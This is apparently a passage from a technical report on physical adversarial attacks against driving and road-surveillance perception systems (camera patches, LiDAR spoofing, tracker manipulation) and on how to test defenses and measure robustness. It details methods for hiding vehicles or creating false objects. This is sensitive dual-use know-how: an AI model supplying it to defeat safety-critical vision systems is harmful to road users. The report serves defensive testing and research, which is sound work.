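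Attackers can prepare for these losses with expectation over transformation, a method that optimizes one pattern over many simulated views. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced it. In slightly simpler notation, the attacker searches for the altered pattern x′ that solves:

maximize E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ × E[distance(t(x′), t(x))]

The original pattern is x, and y is the label the attacker wants. The transformation t represents one random set of conditions, such as a particular angle, distance, brightness and amount of camera noise. P is the probability the model assigns to y under those conditions, and E is the average over all the conditions. The second term penalizes visible changes, and λ sets how heavily. In each round, the software draws a new batch of conditions, calculates the average gradient and adjusts the pattern.

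Athalye and colleagues simulated the color errors of their 3D printer. They printed a turtle and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. An image classifier labeled it "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16, and labeled it correctly in 2. They also printed a baseball that the classifier labeled "espresso" in 59 of 100 photographs.

The method prepares the pattern only for the conditions the attacker included. Covering more conditions usually requires a stronger pattern or makes the attack less effective. In a test by Shrestha and colleagues on 24 images, a decal optimized for a single image made the model miss 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal, but one optimized for all vehicles and views made it miss only 6.5%. An attack that fools a model in one frame may therefore fail a second later.

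### Why a fooled frame may not change the decision

In driving software, a tracker links detections over time and normally drops an object only after the detector misses it in several consecutive frames, such as six. If an attack causes the detector to miss an object in 60% of frames, and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses the object in any given six consecutive frames is about 5%. With a 98% miss rate, the chance is about 89%.

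Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks that hide stop signs make a car run them. They printed signs carrying published attacks and filmed them outdoors at distances from 45 meters down to 4. For each of nine distance ranges, they used at least 400 frames to measure how often a detector found the sign. They then made the sign go undetected in a driving simulator as often as it had in the footage, while a tracker, planner and brakes responded as usual.

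The strongest attack succeeded in 71.2% of frames. Yet in ten runs at each speed from 25 to 35 miles per hour, none of the attacks made the car pass the stop line, because the car was already tracking the stop sign by the time it had to start braking.

The per-frame figure was also misleading because it averages over the nine distance ranges, and beyond 20 meters that detector couldn't find a plain stop sign either. Calculated the same way, a plain sign has a "success rate" of about 66%, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points.

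Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the whole system. Earlier attacks gave all sign sizes in the image equal weight during training. The new method gives small sizes more weight because a sign looks small for most of a car's approach. It also concentrates on distances at which failing to detect the sign can still prevent the car from stopping in time. The table shows how often the car passed the stop line in cases where it always stopped for an unaltered sign.

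| Attack and detector | Speed | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The original zero violation rates also depended on how the car braked. With gentler braking, one of the old attacks caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. An older T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians led to collisions in 47% of runs even before the redesign. The simulator may also have understated the danger because it dropped frames independently of one another, while real misses tend to occur in consecutive frames, which makes a tracker lose an object.

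### Attacks on cars that people can buy

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against one commercial system in real driving. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested whether such success is common in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a paper for the 2025 security conference NDSS. They printed signs using three published hiding attacks, each designed on two substitute models, and drove four popular cars from 2023 and 2024 past them. Not every car could recognize both stop signs and speed limit signs, so there were 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, car and sign type, each tested in three passes.

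The attack worked every time in two of the 30 combinations, both involving stop signs and the same car, and never worked in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models.

Part of the explanation may be that the cars remember signs. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could memorize it. To create a false sign, it has to work only once. If p is the chance of success at each such moment, and the moments are independent:

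chance of hiding a sign = p^m

chance of creating a sign = 1 − (1 − p)^m

m = d / (v × t)

The number of moments m depends on the distance d over which the car can detect the sign, the car's speed v and the time t it needs to memorize a sign. With p at 50% and five moments, hiding a sign works 3% of the time and creating a fake one works 97% of the time. The paper's full version of this calculation lets p vary with distance. By that measure, one hiding attack's success rate dropped from 57% to 7%, even though the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

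The cars' memory of signs can't explain all the failed attacks. Every attack failed on a car that did not remember signs, while the car that two attacks fooled did remember them. The patterns may not have fooled most of the cars' detectors.

The researchers also ran the tests at 5 miles per hour, the speed limit on the rooftop parking lot they used. At that speed, a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 meters, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 miles per hour. If the car needs one second to memorize a sign and the attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, the sign stays hidden for the full 50 meters 9% of the time at 5 miles per hour and 68% of the time at 30. The slow tests may therefore have made hiding a sign look harder than it is on a road.

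Later attacks were designed to keep working over time. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) split a stop-sign pattern disguised as a flower between two pedestrians' T-shirts. In the CARLA simulator, the pair made a car stop in up to half of the runs when they walked alongside it, but never when they stood still. One pedestrian wearing the whole pattern also failed in all ten runs. In this case, the car had to keep detecting the false sign for the attack to work, so the advantage of creating false objects over hiding real ones depends on the system's rules. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed pattern that makes an object's estimated position drift smoothly as the view changes, which caused unnecessary braking in simulation.

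For the road-watching system, the rule for when to raise a flag matters just as much. If one confident frame is enough, a tanker is hard to hide, but a decoy has many chances to trigger a false flag. If the system requires ten consecutive frames, an attacker can hide a tanker by interrupting the sequence every few frames.

### What a failed attack leaves open

Shrestha and colleagues also put printed decals in front of a real camera and detected no success. But their data were consistent with a true success rate of up to 13.3%, which is higher than the 12.1% rate in simulation. The test therefore couldn't show whether the decals never worked or worked as often as the simulation predicted.

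An attack can also fail because of a fault in its own design. When the same team first attacked a segmentation model called UPerNet-Swin-T, the search was not converging, and the success rate was only 0.5%, which could have been mistaken for immunity. After they changed the loss and the way the software represented colors, the rate rose to 5.9%, which was still low but well above the 0.3% for an ordinary decal of the same size.

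A failed attack is evidence only about the pattern, conditions and number of passes tested. An attack that works on 30% of passes would still fail three times in a row about a third of the time. To support a broader claim of safety, testers have to search for attacks on the actual system, with access to its software, and keep trying after the first ones fail. They should also confirm that each printed pattern can fool some system at the test site, such as the model it was designed for. If it can't, the attack may have failed because of the printing or the setup.

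Successful attacks also need to be compared with a control. In the decal study, between half and nine-tenths of the apparent success against object detectors came from having a decal of that size on the vehicle, whatever its pattern.

### A test plan for the road-watching system

The following plan is for a first round of physical tests, after attacks on recordings have produced patterns worth printing.

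| Part of the test | Plan |
|---|---|
| Vehicles | Plain tanker; tanker with a random pattern; tanker with the attack pattern; plain milk tanker; milk tanker disguised as the sought model |
| Distances | 80 to 20 meters, with results for each 10-meter band |
| Light | About 5,000 lux (overcast), 25,000–30,000 lux (bright) and 80,000 lux (direct sun) |
| Speeds | 20 and 60 kilometers an hour |
| Passes | Three for each combination of vehicle, light and speed, or 90 in total |
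| Recorded together | Unprocessed left and right images, exposure settings, time stamps, depth map, color and depth results, tracker output and final flag |
| Independent reference | Distance from a surveyor's laser and brightness from a light meter |

Each pass covers every distance, but the frames within it are not independent trials. At 60 kilometers an hour, the truck crosses the 60-meter range in 3.6 seconds, which gives 72 frames at 20 frames a second, or 12 for each distance band. Three passes are enough to find faults in the setup and choose the most dangerous conditions, but not to establish an error rate. Low sun shining into the lenses needs a separate session because a light meter doesn't measure glare.

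Wang, Xie and colleagues needed more than two hours for 42 passes per car, or about three minutes per pass. At that pace, the 30 passes at one light level would take an hour and a half, plus time to change the coverings on the trucks. Testers should alternate plain and patterned vehicles so that a passing cloud doesn't affect only one kind.

Afterwards, they can replay the unprocessed images on the system's own computer with the original timing. If the replay gives a different flag from the live pass, they should check for delays or dropped frames before attributing the difference to the pattern. If the attack failed, the recordings show whether the color software, the stereo match or the tracker stopped it, and the attackers can design the next pattern against that part.

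## Testing the defenses

An attacker whose paint stops working will try a different pattern. Testers therefore have to try adaptive attacks, which they design with knowledge of the defense. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) note in *MMCert* that strong adaptive attacks have broken most defenses without a mathematical guarantee. They name adversarial training, in which developers train the model on attacks, as the exception.

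Many of the broken defenses had looked strong because their developers tested them with attacks designed for the undefended model. A defense can also stall the attacker's search without removing the weakness. A yes-or-no threshold, for instance, provides no useful gradient for the search, but an adaptive attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation, as Cao and colleagues did for a LiDAR network.

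Adaptive attacks in 2025 got past two defenses: Liu and colleagues' retrained stereo networks and LiDAR pulse coding. Nonaka and colleagues tested their 2026 LiDAR chip only against an older attack.

### Checking whether an object blocks light

A distant or partly hidden car returns few LiDAR points, but detectors learn to recognize it. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) shows how an attacker can exploit this. The researchers took the points of 100 partly hidden cars from recorded scenes and placed them 5 to 8 meters in front of the sensor, where a fully visible car returns far more points. Three detectors still reported every one as a car, nearly always with almost the same confidence. Points from 100 distant cars had the same effect.

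CARLO, one of the paper's defenses, uses the fact that a solid car blocks light. It examines the laser beams aimed at each detected car's bounding box. If many of them passed through the box and hit something behind it, the detection is probably false. SVF, from the same paper, builds a related check into the detector by giving each LiDAR point a confidence score based on the view from the sensor, which requires retraining the detector.

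Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), in *Shadow-Catcher*, check the area behind the object instead. A real object leaves a shadow there, with few or no LiDAR points. If the object is shorter than the sensor, the shadow's length on level ground is:

length = d × h / (H − h)

Here d is the distance to the far side of the object, h is the object's height and H is the sensor's height. A car 1.5 meters high whose far side is 8 meters from a sensor 2 meters above the ground casts a 24-meter shadow. In 120 recorded scenes, Hau and colleagues found shadows behind 597 of 607 objects. Their software, ShadowCatcher, scores any points inside the expected shadow and gives less weight to those near its edges, which are often noise. In tests with false cars, pedestrians and cyclists 5 to 8 meters away, ShadowCatcher was right about 94% of the time and wrongly flagged 6.9% of real objects.

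Those tests assumed that an attacker could inject at most 200 points. Hau and colleagues estimated that, beyond about 10 meters, 200 points would be enough to create a false object with a convincing shadow. They also considered an adaptive attacker who puts points into a real car's shadow so that the software dismisses the car as false. They calculated that this would take at least 200 points if the shadow started out clean, as 86% of real shadows did. Sato and colleagues later injected more than 6,000 points into an older LiDAR, so evaluators can no longer assume a limit of 200.

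The frustum attack avoids these checks without needing more points. If the false points are behind a real car, the car already blocks the beams that would have passed through the false object, and the area behind the false object is already in shadow. Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt the three defenses and placed false points 5 to 16 meters behind real cars. CARLO missed 92.3% to 100% of successful attacks, depending on the detector, and SVF missed 90.3%. ShadowCatcher, tested on four fusion detectors, missed 57.8% to 90.5% and also rejected 64% to 97% of real objects.

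That is far worse than ShadowCatcher's original results. Hallyburton and colleagues point out that the original test used the true boxes around objects instead of a detector's imperfect ones, and that ShadowCatcher's developers tuned its settings on the test data. But Hallyburton's team had no access to the original code, so their version of ShadowCatcher may have been weaker.

They also found that an attacker can use CARLO to hide a real car. False points behind the car make it look as if beams have passed through it, so CARLO rejects it. With 200 randomly scattered points, this worked on roughly 40% of cars 50 meters away. A test that counts only the false cars a defense removes would miss this danger.

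Checks over time are vulnerable to gradual changes. A tracker predicts where a vehicle will be in the next frame and rejects a detection that is too far from the prediction. For distance alone, a common rule accepts a reading if:

(measured distance − predicted distance)² / σ² ≤ 6.6

The expected error is σ, and the limit of 6.6 accepts 99% of genuine readings if errors follow a bell curve. If σ is half a meter, the rule accepts a difference of up to about 1.3 meters. Each accepted reading affects the next prediction, so an attacker can move a false car a long way in small steps. Hallyburton and colleagues did this to a tracker with a 99% rule, using 65 false points per frame. In two seconds, the tracker accepted eight of ten false detections and predicted a collision about one second later.

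Shadows can also reveal objects that a detector has missed. Hau and Demetriou (2022), in *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, search for empty regions in the point cloud and locate the obstacles that cause them. An adversarial traffic cone blocks light even if no network recognizes it. However, its shadow shows only that an object is present and doesn't identify it.

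### Training on attacks

Adversarial training repeats two steps. The developers search for an attack that makes the current model err, then adjust the model to handle it. In symbols, they look for model settings θ that solve:

minimize over θ: average of [max over allowed attacks of L(F(x′; θ), y)]

F is the model, x′ is the attacked input, y is the correct answer and L is the loss. The search inside the brackets takes a lot of computation for physical objects because the software has to simulate what each sensor records.

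In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021), Tu, Li and colleagues used this method to defend a detector that fuses camera and LiDAR features. Their attack places an object on a car's roof and optimizes its shape and colors to hide the car or create false detections elsewhere. To save time, they kept updating one adversarial object during training instead of designing a new one for each step.

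They also added feature denoising to the camera network. Denoising replaces each feature with a weighted average of similar features across the image, which weakens unusual responses to an adversarial pattern. The results come from simulated objects added to recorded street scenes.

| Defense and roof object | Cars hidden | Cases with a false object | Average precision without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
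| None, random object | 5.1% | 4.2% | 0.846 |
| None, adversarial object | 43.2% | 11.8% | 0.846 |
| JPEG compression, adversarial object | 43.2% | 9.5% | 0.845 |
| Adversarial training and denoising, adversarial object | 3.6% | 7.5% | 0.840 |

The trained model missed fewer cars than the undefended model did with a random object on the roof, and it lost little accuracy. But false objects fell by only about a third. Tu and colleagues attribute this to how the detector combines the two sensors. It attaches camera features to LiDAR points that fall on the same part of the image, where points far apart on the road can be only a few pixels apart. The detector can therefore attach features from the roof object to LiDAR points far behind the car and report a vehicle there.

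Such mismatches are more likely because the LiDAR scans continuously while the camera captures a single instant. If the vehicle carrying the sensors is turning at 10 degrees a second and a LiDAR point arrives a twentieth of a second after the image, the point lands about 6 pixels from its correct place, assuming a focal length of 700 pixels. Training can make the camera features less extreme, but it doesn't correct this misalignment.

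Training detectors to reject false LiDAR cars is also difficult. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* reports a simpler experiment in which researchers added false 60-point cars to the training scenes. The attack's success rate fell from 83.6% to 70.1% on one detector and from 88.3% to 79.7% on another. Both detectors also became more than 10% worse at finding the hardest real cars. The training apparently made them less likely to report any car with few points, without enabling them to distinguish false cars from real ones partly hidden by another vehicle.

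Tu and colleagues warn that adversarial training may not protect against kinds of attack it didn't include. A model trained on attacks that use objects on vehicle roofs has not been trained to handle a striped tarpaulin on a tanker's side.

### Detecting unusual color and depth features

*Hardening RGB-D Object Recognition Systems against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Zheng, Demetrio and colleagues, 2023) studied a model that recognizes household objects from color images and depth maps. The model identified 95% of objects correctly with both inputs, 89% with color alone and 82% with depth alone. On a second dataset of cluttered scenes, it identified 92% with both, 87% with color and 40% with depth. The second dataset includes objects that depth alone can't distinguish, such as balls and oranges, just as it can't distinguish the two kinds of tanker.

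Small changes to the color image reduced the combined model's accuracy to zero, while changes to the depth map had to be larger to do the same. A patch on the color image harmed the combined model nearly as much as it harmed a model that used only color. To find out why, Zheng and colleagues compared the features in different layers of each network. The features were more alike across the depth network's layers, which suggests that it had learned a simpler function that small changes disturb less. This explanation is a conjecture, because the comparison doesn't show that similar layers cause the robustness.

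The finding also concerns digital changes to each input separately, so it doesn't apply to a stereo camera, where paint can alter both color and depth.

Their defense rejects objects whose combined features are unusual. During training, it calculates the average features of each class, such as "cereal box." When the model later assigns an object to a class, the defense measures how far the object's features are from that class's average:

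distance = ‖features of the object − average features of the class‖

If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the image without naming the object. Zheng and colleagues set the threshold so that the system would reject 10% of ordinary images.

An adaptive attack then tried to make the model choose a wrong class without triggering a rejection. It replaced the defense's yes-or-no threshold with a smooth curve. As the attack grew stronger, the defended model's accuracy fell more slowly than the undefended model's. With small patches, the defended model's accuracy rose at first, because the patches made the features unusual enough for the defense to reject the images. Larger patches moved the features close to the average for a wrong class, where the defense accepted them.

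Zheng and colleagues counted a rejection under attack as a correct answer, which makes the defense look more useful than it may be on a road. This scoring is reasonable if the aim is to avoid wrong labels. But if a patch on the tanker causes a rejection and nobody acts on that rejection, the tanker passes unchecked, so the rejection rate should be reported separately.

### What a mathematical guarantee covers

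A certified defense comes with a guarantee that no change within stated limits can alter the result. One common method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the model on each copy and returns the most common answer. A small adversarial change hardly affects the mixture of noisy copies, so it can't shift the vote by much. The guarantee holds for changes up to a radius R:

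R = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here, σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is the probability of the most common answer, and p₂ is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 0.25 and the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.32.

R limits the total change to the image, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each color value. When color values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.32 allows very little change. A patch about 2.9 meters square on a tanker 40 meters away covers roughly 50 by 50 pixels in the example camera, or 7,500 color values. If the patch changes each value by 0.5, the total change is 0.5 × √7,500, or about 43, which is 135 times the guaranteed radius. To stay within the radius, an equal change to every value in the patch would have to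 be less than one step on the usual 0–255 scale.

The patch might still fail to fool the model, but the guarantee gives no evidence either way. Increasing the radius to 43 with the same probabilities would require noise with a σ of about 34, which would destroy an image whose values run from 0 to 1.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, certify robustness to a different kind of change, the rotation or movement of a whole vehicle. Turning a car changes too many pixels for a single radius to cover, so they test the car at angles 0.1 degrees apart and use smoothing to cover the angles in between. The guarantee is statistical, with 95% confidence, because it relies on a finite number of noisy samples. It also depends on an assumption, checked by experiment, about how the images change between steps.

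The following table shows the share of 62 simulated scenes in which CLOCs, a detector that combines camera and LiDAR results, found the car ahead with a confidence of at least 0.8. For the two middle columns, Huang and colleagues searched for the angle that gave the worst result.

| Car turned by up to | Without smoothing | With smoothing | Guaranteed with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 100% | 89% | 89% |
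| 15° | 100% | 66% | 66% |
| 20° | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 25° | 21% | 50% | 50% |
| 30° | 3% | 50% | 50% |

Smoothing made detection worse for turns of up to 20 degrees and better for larger ones. The effect also depended on the model. SECOND, a LiDAR-only detector, found no cars at this confidence once Huang and colleagues applied smoothing. FocalsConv, another fusion model, had a guaranteed detection rate of 100% at every angle, but no guarantee that its box would overlap the car by even half. The camera images were only 64 by 87 pixels. The guarantee also doesn't cover paint, patches or false LiDAR points.

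MMCert assumes that an attacker can change only a limited number of pixels or other elements, but can change each one by any amount. It keeps a random sample of pixels from each sensor, makes a prediction from those alone, repeats this many times and takes a vote. If the attacker has changed only a few pixels, most samples contain none of them. When all the votes agree, the result is safe as long as at least half of all possible samples avoid the changed pixels.

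In their road test, Wang and colleagues kept 9,000 of 465,750 pixels from each color image and 1,000 from each depth map. If an attacker changes r pixels in each, the share of samples that avoid them all is about:

(1 − 9,000/465,750)^r × (1 − 1,000/465,750)^r

This falls to one half when r is about 32, so the guarantee covers at most about 32 changed pixels, and fewer when the votes are split. The patch on the tanker would change about 2,500 pixels.

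MMCert did better on a task with fewer, larger elements. In a test of recognizing emotions from video and sound, it guaranteed correct answers for more than 40% of clips when an attacker could change any 8 of 108 video frames and 8 sound frames. It guaranteed none when the attacker could change 10 of each.

The sampling would also make identification harder. If the lettering on a truck covers 500 pixels, each sample would include about 10 of them. That is probably too few for software to read a tanker's markings, although sparse pixels can be enough to mark the road surface because the road is large.

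### Falling back to one sensor or refusing to identify

When sensors disagree, a system can ignore the one that seems unreliable. Zhou and colleagues recommend that future fusion systems estimate each sensor's reliability and adjust how they combine the data. An attacker can then target that estimate too. Suppose the road-watching system relies on depth alone whenever the color image looks suspicious. Someone driving a milk tanker with the right shape could add a suspicious pattern to it so that the system ignores the color image, and the depth software would identify the tanker as the model the system is meant to find.

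The safer response is to withhold the identification, but refusals create work for operators. If the system rejected 10% of the 10,000 vehicles that pass each month, an operator would have 1,000 extra pictures to check, compared with about 60 ordinary flags. An attacker who raised the rejection rate to 50%, perhaps by shining light into a lens, would create 5,000 extra pictures, which would take about 42 hours to check at 30 seconds each.

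If the barrier stays open after a refusal, the driver of a wanted tanker can get through just by making the system refuse, but if it closes, anyone who can cause refusals can block the road. Testers should therefore include attacks meant to cause refusals, and measure how long the system takes to recover and whether the operators can keep up.

### What another sensor can still add

An extra sensor helps most when the attacker can't affect it. In Tu and colleagues' tests on street scenes, an adversarial roof object hid 24% of cars from a LiDAR-only detector. With a camera added, an object designed to fool only the LiDAR part of the system hid 10%. An object designed to fool both parts hid 43%, so adding the camera made the system more vulnerable to an attacker who could target both.

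For the road-watching system, a second stereo pair with a different camera spacing could expose some repeating patterns, because only the false distances change with the spacing. An adaptive test would have to include a search for a pattern that gives both pairs the same wrong distance. The second pair would not protect against a well-made plywood tanker.

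## Measuring robustness and deciding how many trials are enough

When testers compare a defended system with an undefended one, the result can depend on what they choose to count. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it states the failure, the operating conditions and the evidence. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, found many measures for individual algorithms but no universal one. For whole systems, they consider the rate of failure events widely suitable. On the road, such an event is one vehicle's passage that ends in the wrong decision.

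Papers on attacks mostly report other measures. The table gives an invented example of how each measure can mislead.

| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal | A rate of 60% may include 20 tankers in every 100 that the system misses anyway |
| Drop in mAP | Loss of detection quality over a whole test set | One tanker vanishes among 200 trucks, and mAP falls by 0.0005 |
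| Drop in the target's score | Loss of confidence in one object | With a threshold of 0.5, a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 hides nothing, but a fall from 0.55 to 0.45 hides the tanker |
| Depth error | Error in measured distance, often averaged over the image | A truck that fills 2% of the image shifts by 20 meters, and the average error is 0.4 meters |
| Identification error under attack | Share of passages that end with a wrong identification or none | A rate of 40% can mean 40 tankers referred to an operator or 40 that pass unnoticed |

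The mAP example assumes a ten-class detector that misses one truck in 200 and finds the rest. The miss lowers the average precision for trucks by 0.005, and averaging over the ten classes makes the drop in mAP 0.0005.

Of the five measures, identification error is the closest to the decision the system makes, provided that testers report misses, wrong names and refusals separately. The other four help explain why an identification failed.

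### Errors that would have happened anyway

Suppose 100 tankers pass and the system misses 20 of them without any attack. With patterned paint it misses 60, including the same 20. The attack's success rate is 60% if testers divide by all 100 tankers, but 50% (40 of 80) if they leave out the 20 that the system missed without the attack.

Both definitions are in use. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, divides by all adversarial examples. *SAIPAS* (2025), which studies attacks on target recognition in radar images, counts only targets that the model identified correctly without the attack.

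Leaving out the cases that the system got wrong even without the attack can also raise the attack's success rate. In the miniature-road test of MSF-ADV, the attack on the second LiDAR network succeeded at 17 of 20 positions (85%). Cao and colleagues also report that it succeeded at 14 of the 16 positions where the system detected a normal cone (87.5%). At one of the other four positions, the system detected the altered cone but not the normal one.

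A patch can also cause a miss just by covering part of the target, whatever its pattern. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) exclude this effect by counting only images in which a model still locates a person wearing a plain gray patch of the same size. They designed a patch for each of 11 models (six detectors and five small vision-language models) and added the patches to photographs digitally.

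Their measure has a drawback when a model performs poorly even without an attack. On street scenes from Waymo vehicles, the vision-language model InternVL3-2B located the person in only 28% of images without a patch. Its success rate of 35% under attack therefore covers only 305 of 999 images, probably the easier ones. A reader needs the error rates without a patch, with a plain patch and with the attack, as well as the rate for the remaining cases.

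### Boxes that move or break up

Detection tests usually count an object as found if the detector's box and the true box overlap by at least half, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. A detector can fail this test even when it still detects the object, if its box fits poorly.

Liang and colleagues classify failures by whether the model returns no box, a box around the patch, or a box somewhere else. GDINO-Base, a detector that searches for whatever a text describes, failed on 55% of the photographs similar to those used to design its patch, and in more than half of these failures it returned no box. On the Waymo scenes it failed on only 40%, but nearly all of these failures were misplaced boxes. The Waymo failures could still be more dangerous, because a missing box is noticeable, while a misplaced one looks like a normal result to the software that receives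 it.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, argue that the usual measures exaggerate the danger to pedestrians. If a patch breaks one person's box into several small ones, mAP falls because this counts as a miss and several false detections. A car would probably still brake for the small boxes. The researchers therefore count an image as a success for the attacker only if at least one person in it has no box touching them. For one patch and detector, the success rate was 52% by the ordinary measure and 36% by theirs.

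Their measure can give a higher rate than the ordinary one, even though it sounds stricter. Another patch scored 40% by the ordinary measure and 46% by theirs, probably because the ordinary measure counts people and theirs counts images. If an attack hides one of the three people in an image, it has succeeded on a third of the people, but the image counts as a full success.

The argument about braking also doesn't apply to identification. If the road-watching system draws a box around only half of a 12-meter tanker, it calculates a length of 6 meters and may reject the truck.

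A very low mAP is as ambiguous as a stable one. *BadDet+* (2026) examines backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with a model's training so that a chosen trigger later causes errors. One such attack pushed mAP below 0.05 on all three detectors tested, yet it hid 98% of objects from one detector, 44% from another and 29% from the third.

### Depth errors and their averages

Testers can compare an attacked depth map with the true distances or with the map that the same software produces without the attack. Suppose a tanker truck is 40 meters away, the software normally reports 44, and an attack changes the reading to 40. The error against the true distance falls to zero, even though the attack changed the software's estimate by 4 meters.

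*RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss et al., 2025), a benchmark that includes stereo software, measures the change from the normal output and reports accuracy separately. Stability alone is not evidence of quality, since a program that always reported 10 meters would be perfectly stable.

One study applied 20 kinds of non-adversarial disturbance to stereo images. The output of RAFT-Stereo changed by an average of 0.7 pixels when the colors became more saturated and 79 pixels in simulated rain. Over all 20 disturbances, its mean change was 16.6 pixels and its median 7.4. Another network, ACVNet, had a lower mean (15.8) but a higher median (8.2), so which network looks more stable depends on the average used. For a road where it often rains, the rain results are more useful than either average, and ACVNet's output changed by only 13 pixels in simulated rain.

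### Results for each attack and each level of effort

Averaging success rates across attacks obscures the most effective one. If four patterns never hide the tanker and a fifth hides it 90% of the time, the average success rate is 18%, but an attacker who knows about the fifth pattern will use it every time.

Different attacks may also work in different conditions. Suppose one pattern hides the tanker in 30 of 100 passages, all in bright sun, and another hides it in 30 of the other passages, all under cloud. Each has a success rate of 30%, but a driver who checks the weather before choosing a tarpaulin would succeed in 60 of the 100. Testers should therefore report the success rate of each attack, identify the most successful one, and report the rate for an attacker who can choose among them.

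Picking the worst attack from a small test exaggerates its success rate. Suppose ten patterns each have a true success rate of 20% and testers try each one ten times. There is a 72% chance that at least one pattern succeeds four or more times, giving it an apparent rate of 40% or higher. Testers should use the first round to choose the most dangerous pattern, then measure its success rate on a new set of passages.

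A success rate also depends on how hard the attacker tried. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) notes that papers use different success criteria and allow different amounts of computation, which makes their results hard to compare. Instead of reporting a single rate, testers can plot how accuracy falls as the permitted change to the input grows.

The search method can also make a large difference. In the work on MSF-ADV, the gradient-based search made as much progress in 133 rounds as the gradient-free search made in 2,000. A team that tried only the slower search would have concluded that the attack rarely works.

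A stronger attack doesn't always do much more damage. In the camera-radar tests by Zhou and colleagues, the weakest of three settings of vertical motion blur lowered the mAP of the RADIANT detector from 0.363 to 0.290, and the strongest lowered it to 0.272. The weakest setting caused 80% of the loss seen at the strongest. Reporting only the strongest setting would suggest that an attacker needs far more blur than is necessary to do most of this damage.

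For the road-watching system, a curve might show attacks succeeding 0% of the time after a day with published patterns, 15% after a week with a substitute model and 70% after a month with a captured unit. These figures are invented, but such a curve would let the owner compare the results with the attacker described before testing.

### What benchmarks of natural faults measure

Several public benchmarks test how fusion systems cope with bad weather and faulty sensors. In *MultiCorrupt* (2024), Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues applied ten kinds of fault to nuScenes driving scenes, each at three levels of severity. The faults include darkness, fog, snow, missing camera images, fewer LiDAR beams, and misalignment between the sensors in time or position. For each fault, the score is:

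resistance = performance with the fault / performance without it

The overall score is the average over all levels and faults. Because it is a ratio, it can rank a weaker detector higher. A detector whose mAP falls from 0.40 to 0.36 scores 90%, while one whose mAP falls from 0.80 to 0.64 scores 80%, even though the second still detects far more.

CMT was the most resistant of the five detectors in the study. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute this partly to its training, which randomly left out one sensor's data. TransFusion was especially sensitive to LiDAR faults because it identifies candidate object locations using only the point cloud.

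A larger benchmark, *MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), tests 16 faults, six of which combine a camera failure with a LiDAR failure. Losing some camera images or some LiDAR echoes had little effect, but losing both together did substantial harm. Performance on undamaged data predicted resistance to faults poorly. Without faults, Is-Fusion had the best detection score of six models (74.0 out of 100), but it kept only 62% of that score on average when faults were introduced, while CMT started at 72.9 and kept 67%.

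Other recent benchmarks cover different sensors and faults. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) adds controlled blockages of the camera, radar and LiDAR. *DRIVE-C* (2026) covers only a forward-facing camera, with ten scenarios from two recording sessions and no stereo or LiDAR data. MultiCorrupt remains relevant, and *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) lists it among the benchmarks that motivated its tests. According to that paper, published scores from different benchmarks are not directly comparable because the benchmarks differ in how they create faults, set their severity and score the results.

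In *DispBench*, Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues (2025) provide separate tests of stereo networks against 15 natural disturbances and 5 attacks. They found no correlation between a network's resistance to the natural disturbances on computer-generated scenes and its resistance on real driving images. They conclude that simulators such as CARLA can't replace real images in this kind of test. That is a broad conclusion to draw from only two networks, but the result is a good reason to repeat simulated tests on recordings from the actual road.

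None of these natural faults can substitute for an attack, because nobody has searched for the most damaging version. For instance, random dents in the MSF-ADV cone rarely hid it, while optimized dents of similar size always did.

A missing sensor can also do much less harm than an attacked one, as the results for BEVFusion-PKU suggested. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports a similarly small drop for another detector, whose mAP falls from 0.674 to 0.645 without its camera.

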